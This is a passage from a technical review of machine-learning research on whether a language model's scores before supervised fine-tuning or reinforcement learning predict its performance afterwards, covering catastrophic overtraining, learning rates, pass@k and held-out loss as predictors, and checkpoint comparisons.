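The choice of test text may explain some of these errors. Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on the Pile, a collection of text from many kinds of sources. In both groups, the version trained on all seven available sources had the lowest perplexity, and the version trained only on web pages had the highest. Yet the web-only version did better on commonsense reasoning after fine-tuning. Perplexity on the Pile partly measures how much the training text resembled the Pile, and this resemblance may help little in answering everyday questions.

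The learning rate during pre-training had a clearer effect. For each of the seven objectives, the appendix lists versions trained on the same data at five learning rates. In all seven cases, the version with the highest rate had worse perplexity than the one with the lowest rate but a better commonsense score after fine-tuning, so ranking the two by perplexity gives the wrong order. Among the models trained to continue an opening, for example, raising the rate tenfold increased perplexity from about 2.54 to 2.62 and the fine-tuned score from 70.0 to 73.5.

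Zeng and colleagues suspect that their classifier works partly by reversing the prediction from perplexity. This reversal would probably not work across models of different sizes, since larger models usually have both lower perplexity and better results after fine-tuning. Some of the better measurements also did not transfer between tasks. In one comparison of two objectives, accuracy was about 20% on commonsense reasoning and at least 60% on the other two task families.

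### Longer pre-training and worse fine-tuned models

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints of the same model from different points in pre-training. Their main example is OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters whose developers released intermediate checkpoints. The team fine-tuned six of these, taken after 0.04 trillion to 3.1 trillion tokens of pre-training, on instructions paired with good responses. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one that gave the best instruction following.

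The base model kept improving throughout pre-training, but the fine-tuned model did not. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions and responses, the checkpoint pre-trained on about 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It performed about as well as a checkpoint pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The losses are small, but they reverse the order of the checkpoints, so a developer who chose the one with the best base score would have ended up with a worse fine-tuned model.

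The result depended on the task and the model. When the team trained OLMo-1B to handle images as well as text, longer pre-training lowered its scores on some language tests but not on image tasks. The base score therefore ranked the model's late checkpoints wrongly on those language tests. The team found no overtraining in seven-billion-parameter OLMo models up to 3 trillion tokens.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all come from a single run. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pre-training, so later checkpoints had seen more text and had also trained at lower rates. To separate these effects, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

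They first added random noise to the weights of the finished models. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pre-training, an effect the paper calls progressive sensitivity. At first, the benefit of longer pre-training outweighed the extra damage, so perplexity after noise still fell. Eventually the damage grew faster than the benefit, and perplexity after noise rose. This turning point came earlier with more noise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and the turning point came earlier at higher learning rates.

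### A linear model of overtraining

Springer and colleagues also analyse a network simple enough to solve mathematically. It multiplies its input by two matrices of size d × d, and pre-training teaches it to reproduce a target matrix. The network learns the target's features (its singular values, σ₁ > σ₂ > …) one at a time, starting with the largest. In the ideal case, learning feature n lowers the pre-training loss by σₙ². But if someone then adds noise with variance γ² to every weight, the new feature also adds 2dγ²σₙ to the expected loss, because the weights that represent it multiply the noise. The net change is

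(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ.

Once the next feature is smaller than 2dγ², more pre-training makes the noisy network worse. Suppose that 2dγ² is 0.5 and the features are 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2. Leaving out a constant that is the same in every row, the losses are:

| Features learned | Loss before noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.74 |
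| 4 | 0.00 | 1.80 |

The network that handles noise best has learned two features, but someone who looked only at the loss before noise was added would keep training to the end.

Fine-tuning in this model similarly moves each learned feature from its pre-trained value to the value that the new task requires, and leaves unlearned features at zero. Raising a feature from 0.4 to 1.0 adds 0.6², or 0.36, to the pre-training loss, while learning the feature had reduced that loss by only 0.4², or 0.16. The fine-tuned network would therefore do better on the original task if it had never learned that feature. Springer and colleagues prove that overtraining is inevitable in this setting if the new task differs enough from the old one and nothing restrains the changes. A penalty on large changes delays overtraining, but the network then fits the new task less well.

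The theory concerns loss on the pre-training task, so it explains how a model forgets. It does not explain why OLMo-1B also became worse at following instructions, which fine-tuning was meant to teach, because in the linear network learning another feature can only help with the new task.

### Learning rates and other explanations

If longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive, a lower learning rate during fine-tuning might prevent the damage. Springer and colleagues tested this on their 30-million-parameter models by choosing the best rate for each checkpoint and task. On two of six tasks, performance on the fine-tuning task still got worse after very long pre-training. On four of the six, the fine-tuned model became worse at predicting ordinary web text. Even lower rates could reduce this forgetting, but the model would then learn less of the new task. Retuning therefore fully prevents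 the damage only when the best rate falls quickly enough as pre-training gets longer.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at several learning rates and compared the results at equal training loss, when the models fitted the fine-tuning examples equally well. SFT lowered the average score on six tests of general ability in every case, and higher learning rates lowered it more.

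Their measurements suggest that this happens because a model that takes large steps changes more on the way to the same loss, and some of that change overwrites what it learned in pre-training. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubles how far it shifts the model's internal representations, but less than doubles how much it reduces the loss.

Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to the falling learning rate in pre-training. Their explanation depends on sharpness, or how strongly the loss curves around the model's current weights. In a sharper region, the same change to the weights causes more damage. With plain gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate. Cutting the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises that limit from 200 to 2,000, so the base model can settle in a much sharper region. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has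 proved that this rule holds for large language models, whose training is more complicated.

This account fits the 50 models of Zeng and colleagues, where low learning rates in pre-training went with better perplexity and worse fine-tuned scores. However, they did not measure sharpness, and they started from an existing model, so higher rates may have let the models learn more from their new training. The small models of Springer and colleagues fit less clearly. All of them finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those with longer pre-training were more sensitive. A longer run also spends more steps at low rates, which could reconcile the two accounts. But Springer and colleagues found that sharpness predicted the damage well only for very small changes to the weights. Larger changes, including those from fine-tuning, did substantially more damage than predicted, so sharpness at the end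 of pre-training is probably only part of the cause.

The way a developer begins fine-tuning also matters. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the sudden switch to new data with a gradual one, by training on

(1 − α) × pre-training loss + α × fine-tuning loss,

where α rises steadily from 0 to 1 and then stays there. They applied this to OLMo-1B checkpoints with different amounts of pre-training, using two instruction datasets that Springer and colleagues had also used, and report that it reduced the harm from overtraining. The method requires pre-training data, which a developer who starts from someone else's model may not have. For those who do have it, a checkpoint that looks overtrained under ordinary fine-tuning may still be a good starting point.

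*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides some indirect evidence that longer pre-training increases sensitivity in a different kind of language model. It reports experiments that fine-tuned BERT-style models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps and measured how far a small disturbance made otherwise identical runs diverge. More pre-training did not consistently make fine-tuning more stable, and on two tasks the final checkpoint was the least stable. The paper suggests a link to overtraining only as speculation. The models had also passed through their training data about 100 times, so this repetition may have made them brittle instead.

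### Model size and training recipe

It is unclear when overtraining would affect larger models. It appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per parameter. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens has had only about 430 per parameter, and would need 17.5 trillion to reach the same ratio. If the ratio determines when overtraining begins, the tests on seven-billion-parameter models stopped far too early to detect it. If larger models tolerate a higher ratio, overtraining may not appear even at 17.5 trillion tokens. Results from the smallest models cannot resolve this, although some of those models received more than 4,000 tokens per parameter.

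*EvoLM* (2025) trained models of 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters on up to 320 billion tokens each. Their base scores improved steadily, but with rapidly diminishing returns beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. That ratio is much lower than the one at which OLMo-1B got worse after fine-tuning, so slowing improvement in the base model is not in itself a sign of overtraining. In the 11.8-trillion-token production run described earlier, scores after SFT kept rising after base scores had flattened, the opposite of what happened to OLMo-1B.

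The rankings may also depend on the fine-tuning recipe. Zeng and colleagues report no search for the best fine-tuning rate for each of their 50 versions, so some may have finished lower because the shared recipe suited them poorly. Springer and colleagues did search, but they chose the rate that gave the best instruction following, which can sacrifice general ability. A developer who prioritized general ability would choose a different rate and might rank the checkpoints differently. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint of OLMo-1B did worse under the recipes Springer and colleagues tried, but this does not show that its attainable capability is lower.

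## Controlled experiments with reinforcement learning

Researchers test whether a score before RL predicts the score after it by preparing several versions of a model, giving them all the same RL and comparing the results. The versions may differ in how much SFT they had, when their pre-training stopped or how likely they were to produce a particular answer. In most of these experiments, the score from a single attempt predicted poorly which version would score highest after RL, and pass@k with a large k was usually a better predictor. There is much less evidence about which version will gain the most.

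### More SFT, worse results after RL

Kang and colleagues, working at Meta and Virginia Tech, trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO. They started from Llama3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Qwen3-4B, and varied the number of SFT examples, the choice of examples and the number of epochs (full passes through the examples). They scored each model by its pass@1 averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. One RL run took up to five days on a machine with eight GPUs, and the whole project used more than a million GPU hours, so reliably predicting the result of RL from the score after SFT would save a developer a lot of money.

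In one setting with Llama3-8B, a linear fit on the score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) explained 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning (RL). The two scores tended to rise together, but optimizing the SFT score did not optimize the score after RL.

Repeating the SFT examples sometimes raised the score after SFT without raising the score after RL. Eight epochs on the same examples took four times the compute of two epochs and gave a better score after SFT, but a visibly worse score after RL. With Mistral, the score after SFT kept rising for four epochs, while the score after RL stopped rising after two. Some repetition still helped, since in most of the experiments two epochs on half of the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

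Training on the shortest examples in the SFT datasets had a similar effect. It raised the score after SFT faster than training on a random selection, but led to a significantly lower score after RL. The shortest solutions were about 700 tokens long and answered simple questions, such as how long a train takes to cross a bridge, while the longest were about 8,000 tokens. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions are easy to learn because they resemble what the model already writes, and so do less to prepare it for harder problems.

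These results compare levels of performance. One comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, also lets us calculate the gain from RL. Llama trained on varied examples without repetition scored 5% lower after SFT than Llama trained on repeated examples, but 5.94% higher after RL. If these figures are percentage points, as they appear to be, the model that scored lower after SFT gained about 11 points more from RL.

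The same reversal has appeared in quite different tasks. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes agents that learn to navigate software screens, with one to five epochs of SFT before RL. The agent with one epoch began RL with a lower reward than others but finished with the highest reward and the largest gain. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares SFT checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs. RL worked from the 8-epoch checkpoint but failed from the 16-epoch one, even though the latter had the higher pass@1.

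That failure may have been partly technical. RL systems often use one program to generate answers and another to train on them, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This mismatch was about five times larger for the checkpoint at 16 epochs. A training setup that tolerated the mismatch better might have got better results from that checkpoint, in which case its failure is weak evidence about its attainable capability.

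Too little SFT can also limit what RL achieves. In the tool-use study, RL also failed from the one-epoch checkpoint, because the model used its tools often but had not learned to use them effectively. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports RL runs from four SFT checkpoints on a task that requires a model to combine separate skills. At about 2,000 steps of SFT, the score after RL rose sharply, while the score before RL had improved only moderately. Further SFT did no harm. A developer who looked only at the score before RL would have missed how much more RL could achieve.

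### Pass@64 and held-out loss as predictors

Kang and colleagues looked for measurements that would predict the final score better than pass@1 does. GRPO makes progress only on problems the model sometimes solves, so they tried pass@64. They also tried held-out loss (the logarithm of perplexity), which measures how badly the model predicts SFT examples it did not train on.

Held-out loss can reveal when a model has repeated its training examples too many times. In the early epochs, the loss falls as the model learns the general form of a good solution. Later, the model begins to memorize its examples and the loss on new ones rises, even though the benchmark score may still be improving. Kang and colleagues found that versions with a higher loss tended to gain less from RL. *SignalReasoner* (2026) reports results that fit this pattern for a three-billion-parameter model for mathematics about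 wireless signals. Held-out loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684 during SFT and then rose slowly to about 0.71, and RL from the final checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than RL from an earlier one.

The table shows how well each measurement predicted the level after RL. The versions in the first four rows differed in the amount of SFT data and the number of epochs, while those in the last four differed in which examples they trained on. The R² values are for versions left out of the fit.

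| Versions compared | Measure of accuracy | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of Llama, different amounts and epochs | Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | R² | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10 of Mistral, different amounts and epochs | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | R² | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 17 of Llama, different examples | Rank correlation | 0.69 | not usable | 0.94 |
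| | R² | 0.58 | not usable | 0.92 |
| 12 of Mistral, different examples | Rank correlation | 0.70 | not usable | 0.98 |
| | R² | 0.73 | not usable | 0.98 |

Pass@64 ranked the versions better than pass@1 in all four comparisons. Held-out loss did about as well where it was usable.

Held-out loss doesn't give a fair comparison between versions trained on different kinds of examples. If one version trains on short solutions, another trains on long ones, and the test solutions are long, the first will have a higher loss simply because it has learned to write short ones. If each version is tested on examples like its own, the losses are measured on different texts, so comparing them means little. Pass@64 avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the final answers are correct.

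Kang and colleagues recommend discarding any version that has both a lower score and a higher loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64. This requires no RL. To predict the final score in points, the developer must also run RL on a few versions and fit a line to the results. With Llama and different examples, a line fitted to three versions had an R² of 0.89 on the other 14.

The study is large, but each row of the table compares only 10 to 17 versions. The correlations for different examples are averages over three groups of versions with similar SFT budgets. With 12 versions of Mistral, the groups average four each, and swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. The R² values for Mistral with different amounts of data varied too much between random splits to show whether held-out loss or pass@64 was better. The 43% figure also needs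 some caution, because in the table pass@1 had a higher R² on new versions of Llama, where one would normally expect a lower one. The two calculations may cover different sets of versions.

The final scores are also the best results from at least four RL runs, each tested at several checkpoints, so they are closer to the capability a model can reach than to the score a developer should expect from a single run.

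The table leaves out Qwen3-4B, whose final scores hardly varied in the main experiment even though SFT had substantially raised its scores before RL. If every version finishes at the same level, nothing can predict their final order. But gain is then that common level minus the score before RL, so pass@1 before RL would predict gain perfectly, and the version that starts lowest would gain most. Leaving Qwen3-4B out therefore removed a case in which the answers for final level and gain differ almost as much as they can.

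Qwen3's final scores varied more in a further experiment. SFT on the longest examples, or on a mixture of the longest and shortest, improved them, while other choices made them significantly worse. Kang and colleagues do not report how well pass@64 predicted these differences. Their results therefore apply best when the choice of SFT data is known to affect a model's final scores, which a developer may not know before trying RL.

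*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained with different SFT objectives, the rules that determine how much the model learns from each token. The version with the best score before RL had the worst score after it, and pass@k with a large k did not always predict how the versions would rank after RL. The versions in the table, by contrast, all had the same objective, so pass@64 may be more reliable for comparing datasets than for comparing training methods.

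### RL from checkpoints throughout pre-training

Besides applying SFT, researchers can vary the starting point for RL by using checkpoints from different stages of pre-training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) did this with a one-billion-parameter model that they pre-trained on 50 billion tokens. From each checkpoint, they ran RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL, continuing each until the results stopped improving. They measured pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and the harder MATH problems.

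After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Learning the answer format probably explains little of this gain, because the test before RL included eight solved examples that showed the model how to answer, and the test after RL included none. From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct RL matched SFT followed by RL on GSM8K but stayed behind it on MATH.

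Checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k after it, and Bansal and colleagues propose pass@k as a low-compute way to tell whether RL will produce gains. But they compare pass@k before RL with pass@k after it, not with the size of the gain, and better checkpoints would stay better even if RL added the same number of points to every one. The checkpoints also come from only a few pre-training runs, and most abilities improve during pre-training, so the number of tokens a checkpoint was trained on might rank many of them just as well.

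Bansal and colleagues also pre-trained a four-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher on MATH than the smaller model both before and after RL but did not gain more, so its higher final score came mainly from its higher starting point. They then pre-trained a new one-billion-parameter model on the original text plus 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. This model gained substantially more from RL than either of the others.

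The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of more mathematics. The extra text roughly doubled the mathematics but also increased the total by a fifth, and no run added 10 billion tokens of general text for comparison. Some of the new text consisted of solutions to problems like those in MATH, so the benefit to RL may not extend to mathematical text in general. Measuring gain in points also slightly understates the progress of the larger model, which had fewer errors left to remove.

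#### Runs that failed from the same checkpoint

For some checkpoints between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, the outcome depended on the random seed, which determines things such as the order of the data and which answers the model samples. Bansal and colleagues show two RL runs from the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens. In one, pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K rose substantially, while in the other, pass@1 barely changed and pass@32 fell. The rewards on the training problems were nearly identical, so a developer watching them would have had no warning that the results would differ.

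These runs began from the same weights, so no measurement of the starting checkpoint could have predicted which would succeed. The best forecast would give a probability of success and the expected level if the run succeeds. The main results for early checkpoints use the successful seeds, so they show what RL could achieve and overstate what a developer should expect from one attempt. The problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

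#### Pass@32 before and after RL

The effect of RL on pass@32 depended on whether SFT came first. In Bansal and colleagues' GSM8K example, SFT raised pass@32 substantially and RL then lowered it slightly, although pass@1 rose at both steps. When they applied RL directly to the same pre-training checkpoint, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. They suspect that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the training questions, so RL refined those solutions instead of finding new ones.

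Despite these opposite gains, direct RL and SFT followed by RL reached similar pass@32 scores on GSM8K from 10 billion tokens onwards. RL appears to add a lot when applied directly and nothing after SFT, largely because SFT has already raised the score. A forecast of gain therefore needs a specified starting checkpoint. Whether a higher pass@32 means the model has acquired new abilities is part of a wider dispute about sampling studies.

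The rise under direct RL also means that a base model's pass@32 is not a fixed limit on what RL can reach. It may still be a useful predictor, but a developer cannot assume that problems the model fails in all 32 attempts will remain unsolved. SFT on all of the roughly 23 solutions available for each problem beat direct RL on both pass@8 and pass@32. Averaging an SFT update and an RL update at every step also beat direct RL on pass@32. It had the highest pass@32 among methods that used one solution per problem, but a lower pass@1.

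#### The number of attempts

The formula for mixed groups suggests that weak models should benefit from more attempts per problem. To test this, Bansal and colleagues divided GSM8K-style training questions into an easy set, which their model solved at least 16 times in 64 attempts, and a hard set, which it solved at most 8 times. They then trained on each set with either 5 or 64 attempts per question.

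The final scores were similar with 5 and 64 attempts. With 64, the model learned more from each question, but with 5 it needed much less computation to reach a comparable score, especially on the hard set. The similar final scores contrast with the GSM8K experiment by Nie and colleagues, though their runs with four attempts may have needed more than 200 steps.

### Changing the probability of success before RL

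Comparing checkpoints leaves many differences uncontrolled, because a checkpoint with a higher pass@k has usually learned more of other things too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly changed how likely one target behaviour was. They fine-tuned one version of each model to make the behaviour more likely and another to make it less likely, left a third unchanged, and then trained all three with the same RL.

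In the simplest experiment, the target was a film line about a box of chocolates. The model received a reward only if its answer contained the exact line, with a small deduction for extra text. The table lists the chance of producing the line, estimated from 10,000 answers and sorted by its value before RL.

| Model | Starting chance | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
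| Qwen3-8B | Raised | 42.8% | 100.0% | 57.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | Raised | 28.8% | 99.6% | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Raised | 14.0% | 98.7% | 84.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Raised | 8.0% | 92.5% | 84.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | Unchanged | 3.5% | 99.9% | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unchanged | 0.5% | 10.0% | 9.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Unchanged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unchanged | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| All four models | Lowered | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

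The starting chance worked roughly like a threshold for the final level. Every version that began at 3.5% or more ended above 90%, and every version that began at 0.5% or less ended at 10% or lower. The gain did not consistently rise or fall with the starting chance. Above the threshold, versions that started lower mostly gained more because they had more room below 100%, but versions below the threshold gained almost nothing. A line fitted to the top five rows would therefore predict enormous gains for the versions that barely improved.

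The mixed-group formula helps to explain the drop. With eight attempts per group, for example, a model with a 3.5% chance of success would get a learning signal from about a quarter of its groups, while a model with a 0.5% chance would get one from about 4%. Even Qwen2-7B improved little for around 40 steps before its reward began to climb, so a developer who stopped there would have seen a plateau that was only temporary.

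The threshold does not hold for other tasks. Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a single problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The unchanged model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts, slightly above Qwen2-7B's rate for the film line, but training with the same kind of all-or-nothing reward raised this only to 10.2%. The version given a higher starting rate improved from 26.6% to 85.9%.

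#### Partial credit

They then gave the unchanged model credit for partial progress. Another language model checked each solution for five steps, such as finding the right relation between the two unknowns, and gave more credit for later steps. With this reward, the model reached 92.2%, slightly above the final score of the version that had started at 26.6%. The same starting model therefore ended at about 10% or about 92%, depending on the reward, so a forecast based only on its starting chance of success would have been wrong in at least one case.

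For the film line, partial credit depended on how many letters in the model's output would have to change to match the exact text. Partial credit raised the chance of producing the line after training from 10.0% to 48.8% for the unchanged Qwen3-1.7B, and from 0.7% to 7.0% for the unchanged Qwen2-1.5B. It did not help the unchanged Qwen3-8B, which had never produced the line in 10,000 attempts, or any version with a lowered starting chance.

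Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach a model behaviours that it almost never produces. Their successes support this for behaviours that the model initially produced about 0.5% to 4% of the time. No version that had shown no successes at the start learned the exact target. On the AIME problem, the success rate of the version with a lowered chance of success stayed at zero, so a test that counted only correct answers would have shown no gain. But its average reward under partial credit climbed to about 0.6. Since that was the most an incorrect answer could earn, nearly all of its attempts must have come close to a full solution.

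The design gives good evidence that the starting chance affects the outcome, at least for the film line. But each target is a single sentence or problem, and the model is trained and tested on the same one. An ordinary benchmark contains many problems, and progress on some can help with others. It is also much easier to write a reliable check for partial progress when there is only one problem and the developer already knows its solution.

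### Why Qwen gained more than Llama

The evidence about gain is clearest when two models start with similar scores, because any difference in their final scores is then a difference in gain. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same RL to train Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

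Gandhi and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the models tried to solve the problems. They used another language model to count four behaviours in the answers: checking a result, abandoning a failed approach (backtracking), setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. During RL, Qwen checked and backtracked more as it improved, while Llama did little of either throughout.

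The two models differ in many other ways, so this alone does not show that the behaviours caused the gain. The team therefore tried to give Llama the behaviours it lacked by fine-tuning it on 1,000 Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to demonstrate particular behaviours. They call this step priming. After the same RL, Llama primed with backtracking and other behaviours matched or exceeded the original Qwen. When the examples contained all four behaviours, RL strengthened checking and backtracking but reduced the other two.

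Three controls help narrow down what priming did. Llama still finished at only about 30% to 35% when its examples contained no reasoning, and it did no better when they contained filler of the same length as the real reasoning, so longer answers alone were not enough. When every example showed the behaviours but ended in a wrong answer, Llama improved as much as it had with correct examples. It seems to have needed to learn how to search for solutions more than it needed correct examples. Priming could also do harm, as Qwen stopped using the behaviours that had helped it explore after it was trained on examples without reasoning.

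Priming on Countdown examples might have taught Llama something specific to the game. To check this, Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that contained the behaviours and had a language model rewrite them as questions, reasoning and answers. They made a control set from pages that showed little of the behaviours. Llama trained on 8.3 million tokens from the first set gained about as much from RL as Qwen did, while Llama trained on the control set improved only a little. This makes it unlikely that the format or the extra mathematics explains the whole effect.

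These experiments show that a small amount of training, which need not teach correct answers, can greatly change how much a model gains from later RL. With a short priming step, Llama could exceed the 30% it reached without one. It is less clear how useful the behaviours would be for forecasting, because the main comparison covers two small models and one game, in which trying combinations and checking them is an obvious strategy. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to depend on different behaviours. They do not report pass@k at large k before RL, so sampling many attempts at each problem might have revealed the difference between the models without any analysis of their reasoning.

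Even a large gain does not prove that a model learned from its rewards. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics prompts with rewards given at random, regardless of whether its answers were right, and its mathematics scores could still rise. After the same kind of training, a version of OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K. Clay and colleagues suggest that random rewards reinforce whatever a model already tends to do, which helped Qwen because its usual approach to mathematics was often correct. Repeating an RL run with random rewards would help a developer separate this effect from learning from the rewards.

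## Observations of a production run and of released models

Some of the evidence comes from models that were not made for experiments, such as checkpoints from a developer's main pre-training run and models released by different groups. This evidence covers much larger models and more varied training methods than the controlled experiments do. But the models differ from one another in many ways at once, which makes it harder to tell why a forecast worked or failed.

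### A base score that stopped rising

The *No Second Run* team trained 801-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The team applied the same kind of small SFT to a series of checkpoints from this run and tested the resulting models. The SFT examples covered mathematics, science and code in equal parts, plus a little instruction following.

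The average base score had two long plateaus during pre-training, but the score after SFT rose during both. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the base score stayed near 61 while the score after SFT rose from 65.34 to 66.83. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the base score stayed around 65 while the score after SFT rose from 70.54 to 72.93.

The team fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one random seed, so small differences could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the score after SFT went up from one checkpoint to the next in four of five cases in the first period and six of seven in the second. The largest fall was about half a point, so a difference of that size between two checkpoints means little.

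The benchmarks also differed before and after SFT. The base average covers 22 tests, seven of them on commonsense and general knowledge, while the average after SFT covers 13, including recent mathematics competitions and programming contests. The base tests may have been less sensitive to what the model was still learning, so the results don't show that any single test would have stayed flat before SFT and risen after it. The difference between the two averages also has no clear meaning as a gain, so what the team calls headroom is in practice a level of performance.

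The first plateau ended at 7 trillion tokens, when the team cut the share of web text in the training data from 48% to 23% and added more papers, books, and questions with answers. It also changed a setting for how the model represents token positions. The base score had hardly moved for almost 3 trillion tokens, but it then rose from 60.76 to 64.05 within about half a trillion. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the format of test questions. Still, the plateau clearly reflected the data and settings in use at the time, not a limit of the model.

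801-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Before the first plateau, between about 2.2 trillion and 6 trillion tokens, work became much less evenly divided among one layer's experts, and improvement in the base score slowed. The team suggests the two may be linked but did not test this. The score after SFT kept rising during the plateau, so the imbalance did not mean that pre-training had stopped being useful.

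### Ranking checkpoints from one run

The team compared how 23 checkpoints ranked before and after SFT. It ranked the earlier and later checkpoints separately because the earlier ones were worse at following instructions and received two epochs of SFT instead of one. The last column of the table, calculated from the published scores, shows how well pre-training length alone would have ranked the checkpoints.

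| Checkpoints | Range of base scores | Rank correlation, base score and score after SFT | Rank correlation, training length and score after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, from 2.1 to 7 trillion tokens | 2.7 points | 0.796 | 0.96 |
| 10, from 7.5 to 11.5 trillion tokens | 1.2 points | 0.438 | 0.96 |

In both groups, the amount of pre-training predicted performance after fine-tuning better than the base score did, and the latest checkpoint was the best one. This does not always hold, since the latest checkpoints of OLMo-1B performed worse after fine-tuning than some earlier ones.

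The correlation of 0.796 also depends on including early checkpoints. Among the last six checkpoints in the first group, which are from the plateau, it is about −0.55. Of these six, the one with the highest base score ranked third after SFT, and the one with the lowest ranked first. Six checkpoints are too few to establish that the relationship reverses, but the base score clearly did not help to choose among them.

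### Six base models with the same SFT

Base scores were much more useful for comparing different models. The team fine-tuned six base models of similar size on the same SFT data, with these results:

| Base model | Base score, 13 tests | After SFT, 13 general tests | After SFT, 5 specialized tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.67 | 83.76 | 20.54 |
| 801-30B-A3B | 73.13 | 81.34 | 28.70 |
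| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 73.07 | 79.88 | 10.54 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 68.49 | 78.82 | 13.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.16 | 78.27 | 11.36 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 55.73 | 63.48 | 10.72 |

On the general tests, the ranking was the same before and after SFT, probably because the base scores were much further apart. They had a range of 21 points, compared with 1.2 for the later checkpoints of 801-30B-A3B. Zeng and colleagues also found, in their 50 versions of one model, that how well the ranking held depended on how far apart the scores were.

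The base score predicted results on the specialized tests less well, with the rank correlation falling to 0.6. These tests cover long documents, factual knowledge and learning from material in the prompt. 801-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning were almost tied before SFT but 18 points apart on these tests afterwards. This gap may have existed before SFT, since the base tests did not cover long documents. The SFT data may also suit 801-30B-A3B better than the other models, because its developers designed the data.

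### When a lower start overtakes a higher one

The team also measured how quickly different models learn from SFT, which it calls learning aptitude. It fitted the straight line described earlier,

s(N) = b + k log₁₀(N / N₀),

where b is the fitted score at N₀, the first tested amount of data, and k is the slope. If model 1 starts higher but model 2 has the steeper slope, their lines cross at

N = N₀ × 10^((b₁ − b₂) / (k₂ − k₁)).

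In the earlier invented example, model 1 started at 40 with a slope of 5 and model 2 at 30 with a slope of 12. The exponent is 10/7, so model 2 overtakes model 1 at about 27 times N₀. Each model's line also gives the data it needs to reach a chosen score. To reach 45, model 1 needs 10 times N₀ and model 2 needs about 18 times. To reach 50, model 1 needs 100 times and model 2 about 46 times. Which model needs less data therefore depends on the target score.

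Such a crossing happened on BFCL, a test of how well a model calls software functions. After 55 steps of SFT, 801-30B-A3B scored 31.32 and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.04. But 801-30B-A3B had the steeper slope, 8.62 compared with 3.33. From step 697 on, it was ahead at every checkpoint tested for both models, and after 3,485 steps it led 48.65 to 46.26.

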